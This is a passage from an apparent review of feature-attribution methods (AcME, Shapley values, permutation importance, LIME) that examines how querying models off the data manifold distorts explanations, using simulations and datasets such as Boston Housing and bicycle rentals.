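Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, think an explanation is not faithful when it queries the model off the data manifold, the part of the input space where real cases lie. If $n$ features vary in only $d$ independent ways, the data obey $n - d$ constraints, each of which sets an expression in the features equal to zero. Adding any of these expressions to any of the model's $n$ inputs changes its formula but none of its predictions on real cases. Each model therefore belongs to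 an $n(n - d)$-dimensional family of models that make the same predictions on the data.

In a table with columns for height, weight and body mass index, the first two columns determine the third. One model could return the body mass index column, and another could ignore it and divide weight by the square of height. Both would give the same output for every real person. AcME would give body mass index all the credit in the first model and none in the second. Conditional Shapley values would be the same for both because, as Frye and colleagues put it, they reflect the information a feature carries and not its place in the formula.

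They also object that nobody controls what a model does outside its training data, where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved". In their synthetic outlier-detection test, marginal Shapley values picked out the wrong features in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when noise was highest. This objection has less force against AcME because a Shapley calculation replaces large groups of features at once, while AcME replaces only one. With AcME it is therefore clear which change moved the prediction, though less clear why the model responds as it does.

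Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, address that second point. They concede that when someone replaces features and a single trained model's prediction changes, there is no ambiguity about why. But they object that people expect the explanation to describe how the model learned to treat features as evidence, when outside the training data it also depends on the model's random initial weights and on the model prior, meaning the assumptions its designer built in before training. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

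Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, one replaces the word with a placeholder and sees how much the prediction changes. Every explanation therefore uses the model's prediction for the placeholder, which the model can't have learned from the data because the placeholder never appeared in training.

Hase and colleagues worked with text classifiers, and the argument is somewhat weaker for tables because a quantile query, unlike the placeholder, is new only in its combination of values. A linear model predicts blood pressure for the tall, thin man using slopes fitted to data from real people. Its prediction depends on the choice of a straight line but not on the random seed. Two neural networks that differ only in their seeds could differ much more in their predictions for him. Both Frye and colleagues and Taufiq,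 Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, also warn that people can build models whose behaviour away from the data makes explanations misleading.

### Why one method can't satisfy everyone

When two features are always equal in the data, no useful method can both give unused features a score of zero and ignore how the model behaves where there are no data. Let $f = x_1$ and $h = x_2$. These models agree on all the data, so a method that considers only behaviour on the data must give them the same scores. If it must also give unused features zero, then $x_2$ scores zero in $f$ and $x_1$ scores zero in $h$. Both features must therefore score zero in both models, even though the predictions vary.

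This difficulty affects the principles that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes for judging explanations of models that make similar predictions. One principle is that an explanation's quality score should not change when only the model's predictions off the data manifold change. Another is that models with similar predictions but different internal mechanisms should get different explanations. These principles are compatible as long as the models differ somewhere on the data, but they conflict for $f$ and $h$, which differ only in mechanism.

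When the features depend on each other less tightly, as in the example with $g$, the data fill a strip, and one can move $x_2$ a little while holding $x_1$ fixed without leaving it. Such a move changes the output of neither $f$ nor $g$. A method that takes only short steps, such as accumulated local effects, can therefore score $x_2$ as zero in both models. AcME does not score it as zero in both, because its steps run across the feature's whole range. So part of the apparent dispute about principle is about how far to move a feature.

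The two demands are harder to combine within the Shapley framework. Blöbaum and Minorics, who had argued for marginal expectations in 2019, later accepted the worry about regions without data. With Taufiq, they point out that a model can match the true function perfectly on training and test data and still have very different Shapley values. They still reject conditional expectations because these can give similar credit to two correlated features when the model uses only one. As a compromise, they set the known inputs as before but average only over the resulting points that lie on the data manifold.

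Their formula still credits the unused feature when applied to $f = x_1$ in the strip. When both features equal 2, fixing $x_2$ leaves only points where $x_1$ is between 1 and 3, so the average prediction rises from 0 to 2. Adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes nothing, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1, or half of the total. Taufiq and colleagues show that their method is less sensitive to the feature distribution than conditional Shapley values, but the method doesn't guarantee a value of zero for a feature the model ignores.

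*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods whose attributions add up to the prediction, treats the dispute as a choice between two questions. Marginal values describe how the prediction changes if a feature is forced to a different value, while conditional values describe what prediction to expect after observing the feature. The survey calls a model's behaviour off the data manifold "extrapolation, not interpretation", but still recommends marginal Shapley values as the default for tree models of tabular data. It suggests also discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. This advice is sensible, but a default that relies on extrapolation has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

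### What the explanation is for

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reach a similar position. They argue that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general, and that the choice matters only when features are dependent. They prefer the marginal kind for most explanations of a model.

An engineer debugging a deployed model needs to know how it responds to the numbers it receives, for example when a weight column suddenly arrives in pounds. Marginal queries suit this task, and crediting a column the model never reads would mislead the engineer. Marginal queries are less useful for finding indirect reliance. A lender may leave sex out of a model whose other columns reveal it. AcME can't score a column the model doesn't receive, while conditional Shapley values can, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary check of correlations could find the same proxies.

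**Predicting the response to unusual inputs.** Broken sensors, typing errors and new kinds of customer produce combinations missing from the training data. The user then needs to know how $f$ and $g$ differ, and an explanation that treated them alike would hide this. AcME's query at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$ directly measures $g$'s output there. But the queries cover only one line per feature through a single baseline, so they can easily miss odd behaviour elsewhere, and retraining the model may change the results. The individual dots are more useful than the score, which doesn't show where the large changes occur.

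When the goal is to learn about the world, the difference between $f$ and $g$ is a nuisance, because no observation supports it. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, conditional Shapley values come to depend only on how well the features predict the outcome. They checked this on survey data, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. The conditional values for one random forest agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature, which they measured by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. AcME's scores have no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues also found that conditional values recovered more of the genes behind a simulated drug response, because these values spread credit over correlated genes that a sparse model had left out.

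Staying within the data is not enough to justify claims about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, another popular explanation method. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. In simulations, such explanations often failed to match the true effects, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate. One cause is that the sign of a SHAP value depends on whether the case is above or below the feature's mean, so a feature that always raises the outcome can get a negative value. AcME's dots avoid this problem because they show which way the prediction moves. But they still describe a model, so Ragodos and colleagues' advice to use explanations to propose hypotheses, not to confirm them, also applies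 to AcME.

**Advising a person what to change.** Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set as many as ten of them to the mean, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. They take this as support for marginal values, but the support is weak because the test almost guaranteed that the marginal ranking would do better. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and setting the feature to the mean lowers the model's log odds by exactly this amount.

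A real applicant also can't change one column and keep the rest fixed. Closing bank accounts may change the length of a credit history, and a higher income may change the amount someone asks to borrow. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument covers typing a new number into the program, and explicitly leaves out the causal relations between features in the world. The what-if reading of the Boston plot has the same gap. Advising someone where to buy requires knowing what else changes with the location, and neither marginal nor conditional values provide that information.

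Helping someone review a flagged case is the use closest to what AcME's designers had in mind. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, cases to judge with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none, and collected 3,735 reviews. The participants saw bar charts rather than dots. They judged the cases, not the models, so the study can't settle which explanation was most faithful. No kind of explanation reliably made their decisions more accurate. The one they found clearest drew each missing feature independently from its marginal distribution, which breaks every dependence between those features. Compared with no explanation, conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and explanations that used the mean as a baseline, as global AcME does, raised them by 49%.

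## Simulations where the right answer is known

Nobody knows what blood pressure the man of 190 cm and 55 kg should have, so we can't measure the error in a model's prediction for him. In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that produces the outcome, so the right answer is known for every combination of features, including those that never occur in the training data. The researcher can then apply the same explanation method to the formula and the fitted model and compare the results. If the model matches the formula wherever there are data but the explanations differ, the difference must come from the regions without data.

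In such a test, an explanation is right if it agrees with the formula, so the test measures faithfulness to learned structure. An explanation that disagrees with the formula may still be faithful to the function, because the fitted model may respond to a feature that the formula ignores.

### Ten features and a linear truth

The best-known simulation of this kind is in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). They cite reports going back to 2007 that random forest importance scores favour correlated features, and they believed they were the first to explain this by extrapolation. A later version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), appeared in a statistics journal.

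Their test has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a linear formula:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Hooker and Mentch set the standard deviation of the noise $\varepsilon$ to only 0.1 to make the effects easy to see. A Gaussian copula gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the other eight features are independent. Since all ten features have the same scale, their coefficients give the right ranking. $x_{10}$ comes first, then $x_9$, then $x_1$ through $x_5$ in a five-way tie, with $x_6$ last.

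Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 rows and fitted a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear regression. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. With no correlation, all three models gave the right order, including the tie. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose true coefficient is 20% larger. The linear regression still gave the right order.

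The correlation leaves two corners of the data empty. The chance that a row has $x_1$ in its top tenth and $x_2$ in its bottom tenth is less than one in a hundred million, whereas shuffling puts about one row in a hundred there. Linear regression is immune because it has only one slope per feature. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance, summed over the rows, is

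$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient, $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in row $i$, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean. Nothing in this expression depends on the other features. A shuffled row may land in an empty corner, but the model applies the same slope there as everywhere else.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of rows. With few rows, any correlation made the pair look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, moved closer to the correct value of 4 as the number of rows grew to 5,000, but it stayed at 5 or more. That makes sense, because 5,000 rows leave the far corners about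 as empty as 2,000 do.

### What trees and networks do in an empty corner

In a smaller simulation, Hooker and Mentch set $y = x_1$ plus a little noise and kept the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0.9. They drew 200 points, fitted a forest, and repeated this 100 times. On a plot with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical, the correct predictions form vertical bands because $x_2$ has no effect. The forest reproduced those bands only among the data, which lie along the diagonal. Towards the empty corners the bands tilted, so changing $x_2$ there changed the prediction.

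This follows from how trees make predictions:

1. A tree cuts the map into rectangles, called leaves. Its prediction for a query is the average outcome of the training points in the leaf where the query falls.
2. Every leaf contains some training points. The leaf that covers the bottom-right corner, where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, therefore has to stretch until it reaches the data.
3. It can stretch up the right-hand edge, to points where both features are high, or left along the bottom edge, to points where both are low.
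4. Which way it stretches varies from tree to tree, since each tree sees a different random sample of rows and chooses among random features at each cut. Many trees cut on $x_2$, which is a good stand-in for $x_1$ among the data.
5. The forest averages the high predictions from leaves that stretch up with the low predictions from leaves that stretch left, and the result lies in between.

When both features are 0.9 and a query lowers $x_2$ to 0.1, the right prediction stays at 0.9. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of the trees average points near 0.9 and 30% average points near 0.1. The forest then predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and any method that shuffles or replaces $x_2$ will attribute the drop of 0.24 to $x_2$.

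As a rough sketch, then, the forest's prediction at a point $(a, b)$ far from the diagonal is

$$\hat{f}(a, b) \approx (1 - w)\,a + w\,b$$

where $w$ is the share of trees whose leaves reach points with $x_2$ near $b$. The forest behaves as if $x_2$ had a coefficient of $w$. Among the data $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so this formula and the true one give nearly the same predictions, and no training row can tell them apart.

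In this sketch, averaging distant leaves can move credit from one tied feature to the other, but it can't explain why both would look more important. In the ten-feature test, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have a coefficient of 1, so their combined contribution at $(a, b)$ should be $a + b$. A tree whose leaf reaches points near $a$ gives about $2a$, and one whose leaf reaches points near $b$ gives about $2b$. If half the trees do each, the average is the correct $a + b$.

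Hooker and Mentch recognize this and add a second cause. A forest flattens the response near the edges of the data because each leaf averages extreme points with less extreme ones. When two features rise and fall together, their joint effect is stronger, so the trees split on them more often and flatten their effect less. The pair may outrank $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ partly because the forest captures its effect more fully. This part of the over-ranking comes more from how well the model fits than from extrapolation, and the ten-feature results don't show how large it is.

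**Neural networks.** Hooker and Mentch also fitted 100 networks to data from the two-feature formula. The main problem was variance. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions grew sharply away from the data, so one network might predict too much in a corner where another predicts too little. These errors do not cancel in an importance score, because permutation importance counts a change in either direction as lost accuracy and AcME takes the absolute value of each change. An irrelevant feature therefore gets a positive score either way. An analyst who refits the network several times would at least see the scores vary, whereas a forest's bias recurs with every refit.

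The ICE curves from these simulations are most relevant to local AcME plots. In the two-feature data, the curves followed the truth reasonably well where there were training points but could be far from it elsewhere. In the ten-feature test, Hooker and Mentch traced curves from 11 reference cases with $x_1 = x_2$, so each curve started among the data. With a correlation of 0.9, the network's curves departed considerably from the true line even after averaging over 50 fitted networks. An AcME user has only one fitted network and would usually see a larger error.

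### A repeat of the test

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test in different software, again with 2,000 rows, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. They confirmed only part of the original finding. When the correlation rose to 0.9, the unrestricted permutation scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose for the random forest, as before, but for the neural network they stayed close to their values without correlation, as they did for the linear regression.

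The models' accuracy on fresh data suggests a reason. The network and the linear regression both had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise and so about as low as the error could get. The forest's error was 0.12, and it explained 85% of the variance, compared with 99% for the other two. A network that fits a linear formula this well has probably learned something close to a linear function, and may have continued it into the empty corners. Borgonovo and colleagues don't test this explanation, and differences in training settings could also be responsible. Either way, knowing that a model is a neural network isn't enough to predict how it will extrapolate, whereas the evidence against forests is more consistent.

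Unlike Hooker and Mentch, Borgonovo and colleagues use as their benchmark the permutation importance of the true formula when each feature's new values are drawn from its conditional distribution. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, this benchmark is 0.1667 when they are uncorrelated and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9, because $x_2$ then largely determines $x_1$ and redrawing $x_1$ hardly changes its value.

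The linear regression's unrestricted score for $x_1$ stays near 0.1667, five times the benchmark value. The gap exists because the score measures how strongly the formula responds to $x_1$, while the benchmark measures how much $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known. Extrapolation accounts for none of it, since the regression's slope is right everywhere, in the corners as well as on the diagonal. For the forest, then, only the part of the score above 0.1667 is evidence of the kind of error Hooker and Mentch describe.

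### Newer models for tables

Random forests and small neural networks have been in use for decades. The more recent TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its developers pretrained it on about 130 million synthetic data sets. It takes the rows of a new table as context and predicts further cases without additional training.

The pretraining gives little reason to expect the model to extrapolate well. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which applies version 2 of TabPFN to forecasting, explains that each synthetic table was split at random into rows with known outcomes and rows to predict. The outcomes to predict therefore usually lay within the range of the known ones, so the model learned to interpolate.

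Experiments with version 2 fit this account. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave it 11 or 31 noisy points from simple functions between −1 and 1 and had it predict over the range −4.5 to 4.5. Beyond the data, the predictions stayed at roughly the last observed level. For a straight line, the model's 95% prediction intervals were more than ten times as wide outside the data as inside, and they contained 93% to 98% of new outcomes there, compared with only 43% to 68% for a parabola. AcME uses only a single number for each prediction and ignores the interval, so a prediction with a very wide interval counts as much as one with a narrow interval.

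Version 2.5 extrapolates differently. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics problems into tables of exact calculations, such as a price after a discount and a tax. They withheld the 20% of rows with the largest outcomes and tested whether models trained on the rest could predict them. In 82% of the withheld rows, every main input was within its training range, so the withheld rows were extreme mainly in their outcomes. The table gives the median $R^2$ over 100 such calculations, with 102 training rows each. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average of the withheld outcomes.

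| Model | Median $R^2$ on the largest outcomes |
|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Linear regression | −0.76 |
| TabM (neural network) | −1.18 |
| TabPFN 2 | −1.34 |
| Always the largest training outcome | −1.67 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | −3.35 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | −4.06 |
| Random forest | −4.30 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | −4.35 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | −5.22 |

On withheld rows chosen at random, TabPFN 2.5 had a median $R^2$ of 0.999. Its predictions followed the trend into larger outcomes but seldom matched the underlying rule. Rounded to a whole number, they were exactly right for 7.8% of the largest outcomes, compared with 39.5% of the randomly withheld ones. Increasing the row limit sixteenfold raised the share for the largest outcomes by only 0.4 percentage points.

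A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, however unrealistic the query. This makes it poor at extrapolating, but it also limits how much one stray prediction from a quantile query can add to an AcME score. Linear models and most neural networks have no such limit.

The two versions of TabPFN could give quite different AcME scores for the same table. Zhang and colleagues mention that the developers have since released TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which may extrapolate differently again. None of these studies covers the typical quantile query, which keeps each feature within its range but breaks a correlation between features. Zhang and colleagues ran a test with two features, but their training points formed a regular grid over the whole square, leaving no corner empty. Hooker and Mentch's two-feature data would be an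 easy way to test these models.

### Fifty features at the Bank of England

Cickovic and Serafino described a larger simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They simulated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 features, once with independent features and once with correlated ones. The outcome was again a linear combination of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

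They scored the explanations by comparing each ranking of the features with the ranking by true coefficients, using Spearman's rank correlation for the top ten features. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and negative when they tend to reverse each other. With independent features, scores were close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

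Cickovic and Serafino blame the methods' assumption that features are independent. Extrapolation is one way that assumption can do harm, but their design can't isolate this effect because it compares the explanations with the true coefficients rather than with what the fitted models learned. Suppose two features are strongly correlated and only one affects the outcome. A forest or a network may rely on both, even for ordinary cases in the middle of the data. An explanation that divides the credit between them describes the model correctly but scores worse because it disagrees with the true coefficients.

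Estimation error also lowers the agreement. When features are correlated, their separate effects are harder to estimate, so fitted slopes vary more from sample to sample. With 50,000 rows, this should matter little for a linear regression unless the noise is large or some features nearly duplicate others. It may matter more for the flexible models. The linear regression is also a useful control because its slopes are the same everywhere, so extrapolation can't explain any fall in agreement for that model under permutation importance or partial dependence.

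The blog post calls the features "even mildly correlated" because the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20. This median is a poor guide to how far a shuffled row lands from the data, which depends on how well all the other features together predict the shuffled one. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.20, the other 49 features would predict only about 18% of a feature's variance. But if each of the 50 features were a random mixture of the same dozen hidden factors, the median absolute correlation would also be about 0.2, and any twelve features would normally determine the other 38 exactly. The simulation also included some stronger correlations, so its features may have been strongly dependent.

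The study is good evidence that an analyst shouldn't infer true effects from a feature ranking when features are correlated. It doesn't estimate how much of the error comes from extrapolation.

### AcME's own tests

Dandolo and colleagues also tested AcME on simulated data. They generated 200 rows with eight independent, normally distributed features and calculated the outcome using a linear formula with coefficients of 10, 20, −10, 0.3, 1, 0, 0 and −0.5. They fitted a linear model and compared AcME's feature ranking with the true one using normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives the most weight to the top places. AcME scored 0.9998 out of 1, and scored the same in a second test where three of the features had a larger variance than the others.

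These tests show that the method works in the simplest case, but they could not have revealed an extrapolation problem. The features were independent, so no query could break a correlation. And the fitted model was linear, so a broken correlation would have done no harm anyway. In a linear model, each query changes the prediction by $\hat\beta_j(x_{j,q} - \bar{x}_j)$, and the AcME score reduces to

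$$I_j = |\hat\beta_j| \times \frac{r_j}{s_j} \times \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q |x_{j,q} - \bar{x}_j|$$

where $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the range and standard deviation of the feature's own quantiles. As with permutation importance, the other features do not appear. Correlation could affect the score only by making $\hat\beta_j$ less accurate. If Dandolo and colleagues had tied the first two features together with a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of those coefficients would have risen from about 0.07 to about 0.16. With true coefficients of 10 and 20, AcME would still have ranked them correctly.

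The measure also penalizes some ranking errors very little. In the first test, AcME ranked the feature with a coefficient of 0.3 last, behind two features with no effect, and still scored 0.9998. Under the usual formula, with the size of each coefficient as its true value, ranking an irrelevant feature fourth would still give a score of about 0.998. Misplaced weak features are what one would expect from a few stray predictions, so a useful test would have to report the ranks themselves.

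Hooker and Mentch argue that permutation scores mislead when features are correlated and the model is flexible, but that neither condition is enough alone. The AcME tests met neither condition. No published study appears to have tested AcME itself on dependent features where the right answer is known.

### From shuffled rows to quantile queries

Evidence about permutation therefore has to substitute for evidence about AcME, and it is a better substitute for local explanations than for global ones. Pooling the queries from local AcME explanations of every row in a table would give nearly the same artificial rows as repeated shuffling, since both draw on the same marginal distribution. The errors that Hooker and Mentch found in the corners should therefore appear in local AcME plots too, concentrated in those for cases near the ends of the data. Plots of central cases should be more accurate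 than the permutation results suggest.

Global AcME never queries the model in the corners. In the ten-feature test with a correlation of 0.9, about 20% of its queries with 50 quantiles would fall outside the region that holds 99% of the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$, compared with about 35% of shuffled rows. Those queries are also less extreme than the worst shuffled rows.

Less extreme queries don't guarantee a smaller error, though. In the two-feature case, a global query that sets $x_2$ to its lowest value and leaves $x_1$ at 0.5 is still well away from the diagonal. A tree can group that query in a leaf with training points near the middle, where the outcome is about 0.5, or with points near the bottom corner, where it is close to 0. The forest would average the two and assign some importance to $x_2$, and AcME's formula magnifies changes that occur only at the ends of a feature's range. Neural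 networks carry a further risk of error. Hooker and Mentch found that correlation made the partial dependence of their networks vary more from fit to fit, and global AcME lacks the averaging over rows that makes partial dependence more stable.

So global AcME should make the same kinds of error as permutation importance, but the simulations don't show whether those errors would be larger or smaller. In the ten-feature test, overestimating the effect of $x_1$ by only 20% would make it appear as important as $x_9$ under either method. Checking this directly would take little compute, since AcME with 50 quantiles needs just 500 predictions for each fitted model.

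## Evidence from real datasets and anomaly detectors

Researchers don't know the formula that produced a real dataset, so they can't be certain which ranking of the features is right. They can still measure whether two explanation methods disagree about the same model, and how far the altered rows lie from real ones. Disagreement or a large distance can suggest that a score comes from extrapolation, but neither proves it, because methods also disagree for other reasons and a model can make sensible predictions far from its training data.

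### Boston Housing and the distance to work

Dandolo and colleagues compared AcME with KernelSHAP on the Boston Housing data, where each row describes a neighbourhood. For a linear regression, both methods ranked the share of residents with low income or little education as the most important feature. For a random forest, both ranked that feature and the average number of rooms as the top two.

For the forest, AcME and KernelSHAP differed mainly on distance to employment centres. AcME gave this feature a higher score because the forest predicted very high prices at its lowest quantiles. KernelSHAP ranked it third, but with about the same importance as five other features.

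A disagreement like this isn't enough to show extrapolation, because the two methods also disagreed on the linear regression, where KernelSHAP ranked access to radial highways third and AcME ranked it sixth. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so extrapolation can't explain that difference. It comes from AcME's formula, which multiplies a feature's average effect by the ratio of its range to its standard deviation. According to summary statistics in Anaconda's *Using statistics*, a software tutorial, this ratio is about 7 for the number of rooms. For the highway index it is less than 3, because at least a quarter of the neighbourhoods share its highest value.

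The same tutorial has most of the figures needed to check the queries for distance. Distance has a mean of 3.80 and runs from 1.13 to 12.13. Its correlation is −0.77 with air pollution, −0.75 with the share of homes built before 1940, and −0.71 with the share of land used for industry and similar business. The lowest query sets distance to 1.13 and leaves the other features at their means. If the relationships were straight lines, a neighbourhood that close in would look rather different:

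| Feature | Value in the query | Expected at a distance of 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric oxides (parts per 10 million) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Homes built before 1940 | 69% | 95% |
| Industrial and similar land | 11% | 17% |

ISLP's *Linear Regression*, a computer lab from a statistics textbook, gives the distance feature a variance inflation factor of 3.95 with one of the 13 features left out. An exercise on Dodona, a site for learning to program, gives 3.96 with all 13. The other features therefore predict about three quarters of the variance in distance. By the distance formula given earlier, the lowest query is 2.5 conditional standard deviations from what the other features predict. Under a normal model, about one row in 85 would be at least that far off, so the query is unusual but not absurd.

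That figure is probably too low, because distance has a long upper tail that inflates its standard deviation. If quantiles are mapped to a normal distribution, the lowest of 506 values is about 3 standard deviations below the median. If the variance inflation factor were the same on that scale, the query would be about 6 conditional standard deviations out. But this scale exaggerates the gap if several neighbourhoods have distances close to the lowest. The published statistics are therefore consistent with a query anywhere from mildly unusual to far outside the data.

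On the original scale, the highest query is 7.9 conditional standard deviations out, much farther than the lowest. The low end raised the score, though, so being far from the data doesn't by itself produce an odd prediction.

The forest may also have learned something real about short distances. In Anaconda's linear regression on all the data, predicted prices rise by about $1,500 for each unit closer to the employment centres when the other features are held fixed, even though prices and distance have a correlation of +0.25. Comparisons among real neighbourhoods therefore give some support to the direction of AcME's effect. In the linear model, though, going from the mean distance to the lowest adds only about $3,900.

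The forest could have learned to predict a larger jump from a few expensive neighbourhoods near the centre. It would then be applying a pattern from real places to an average neighbourhood that may not exist. Extrapolation could explain the high score for distance, but nobody has shown that it does. Comparing the lowest queries with the nearest real rows would be a good first test.

### Agreement between methods and the retraining check

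Dandolo and colleagues treat agreement with KernelSHAP as a sign of quality. They repeated the comparison on three other data sets, on glass types, wine quality and students' exam marks, and judged the results similar by looking at the plots. They report Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, only for comparing KernelSHAP with versions of it that need less computation.

Agreement between AcME and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that either is faithful, because both methods combine values that may never occur together. In the exam data, the model predicts a student's mathematics mark from features that include reading and writing marks. Students who read well usually write well, but AcME holds the reading mark at its mean while lowering the writing mark to the worst in the data, and KernelSHAP can pair one student's reading mark with another's writing mark. If the model gives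 unreliable predictions for such combinations, both methods may report the same wrong importance.

Still, agreement rules out some errors, because the two methods make different queries. The earlier model $g$ matches $f = x_1$ wherever there are data but adds a large term in the empty corners, and AcME scored $x_2$ nearly as high as $x_1$. If KernelSHAP fills in missing features from whole rows, as its usual software does, it would give $x_2$ exactly zero for any case where the two features are equal, because the extra term raises the prediction when $x_2$ is added before $x_1$ and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2$ is added after. This disagreement between the methods would have been a useful warning.

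Dandolo and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on KernelSHAP. For each type of model, they trained one new model on the five features AcME ranked highest and another on the remaining eight. These are the mean squared errors:

| Features used | Linear regression | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 21.89 | 1.54 | 0.52 |
| AcME's top five | 26.01 | 2.40 | 0.86 |
| Other eight | 55.15 | 4.42 | 3.80 |

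The top five did better every time, so as a group they carry more information about prices than the other eight. The check avoids extrapolation because the new models use only real rows. But it doesn't test the order within the five or the size of each score. If AcME's score for distance were twice what it should be, the check would still succeed as long as distance belonged in the top five.

The errors also appear to have been measured on the training rows. The log-likelihood that Anaconda reports for a linear regression on all 506 rows implies a training error of 21.89, the same figure as in the table. When Anaconda held back a quarter of the rows for testing, the error on them was 29.79. The very small errors for the forest and CatBoost suggest that they were measured on training rows too.

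Flexible models can fit training rows well with almost any features. Even with the eight features that AcME ranked lowest, the forest explained about 95% of the variance in price. There are only 1,287 ways to choose five features from 13, so a stronger check would compare AcME's top five with the other sets on new data.

### Temperature and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch compared the feature rankings from two importance measures on hourly data from a bicycle-sharing scheme. They used a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. The first measure was ordinary permutation importance, calculated for each tree on rows it had not trained on. The second was the drop in accuracy when they shuffled a feature and trained a new forest on the shuffled data.

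Many features ranked similarly under both measures, but temperature ranked high by permutation and low after retraining. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst using permutation to select features might have kept temperature instead of the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

Extrapolation is one possible reason. Shuffling can put a summer temperature on a winter row, and the original forest must then predict for a combination it has rarely or never seen. But the two measures also capture different things. The original forest may rely heavily on temperature for ordinary rows, even if a new forest predicts nearly as well from the season and the month.

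The two measures would differ even for a linear model, which has no extrapolation problem. Hooker and Mentch prove that for least squares, a feature's importance after retraining is roughly its permutation importance multiplied by the share of its variance that the other features can't predict. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the retrained score is about a fifth of the permutation score. The bicycle example therefore shows that the choice of measure can change a feature's rank a lot in real data, but not how much of the change comes from extrapolation. The same caution would apply to AcME, because it also explains the original model and doesn't measure how well a retrained model could do without a feature.

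### Changing the samples in LIME

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, November 2026) addresses the question more directly because it varied the artificial rows and measured how unusual they were. It tested LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the original model on them, and gives the copies closest to the case the most weight in the fit. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

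Burger used the Adult data, which come from a US census, and trained a random forest on six features: age, weekly working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. He explained 250 cases, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data. For each case he made 1,500 copies in each of six ways:

| How Burger made the copies | Copies flagged as unusual | Top feature differed from the reference |
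|---|---|---|
| Whole rows from the 150 nearest training rows (reference) | 4.2% | – |
| A second draw of whole rows | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Age and working hours shuffled | 4.4% | 16.4% |
| The four categorical features shuffled | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| All six features shuffled | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampling | 35.9% | 90.0% |

To decide which copies were unusual, Burger measured each copy's distances to its 15 nearest neighbours among real rows he had set aside. He chose a threshold to flag about 10% of real rows, and it flagged 10.1% of the real rows in a separate test set.

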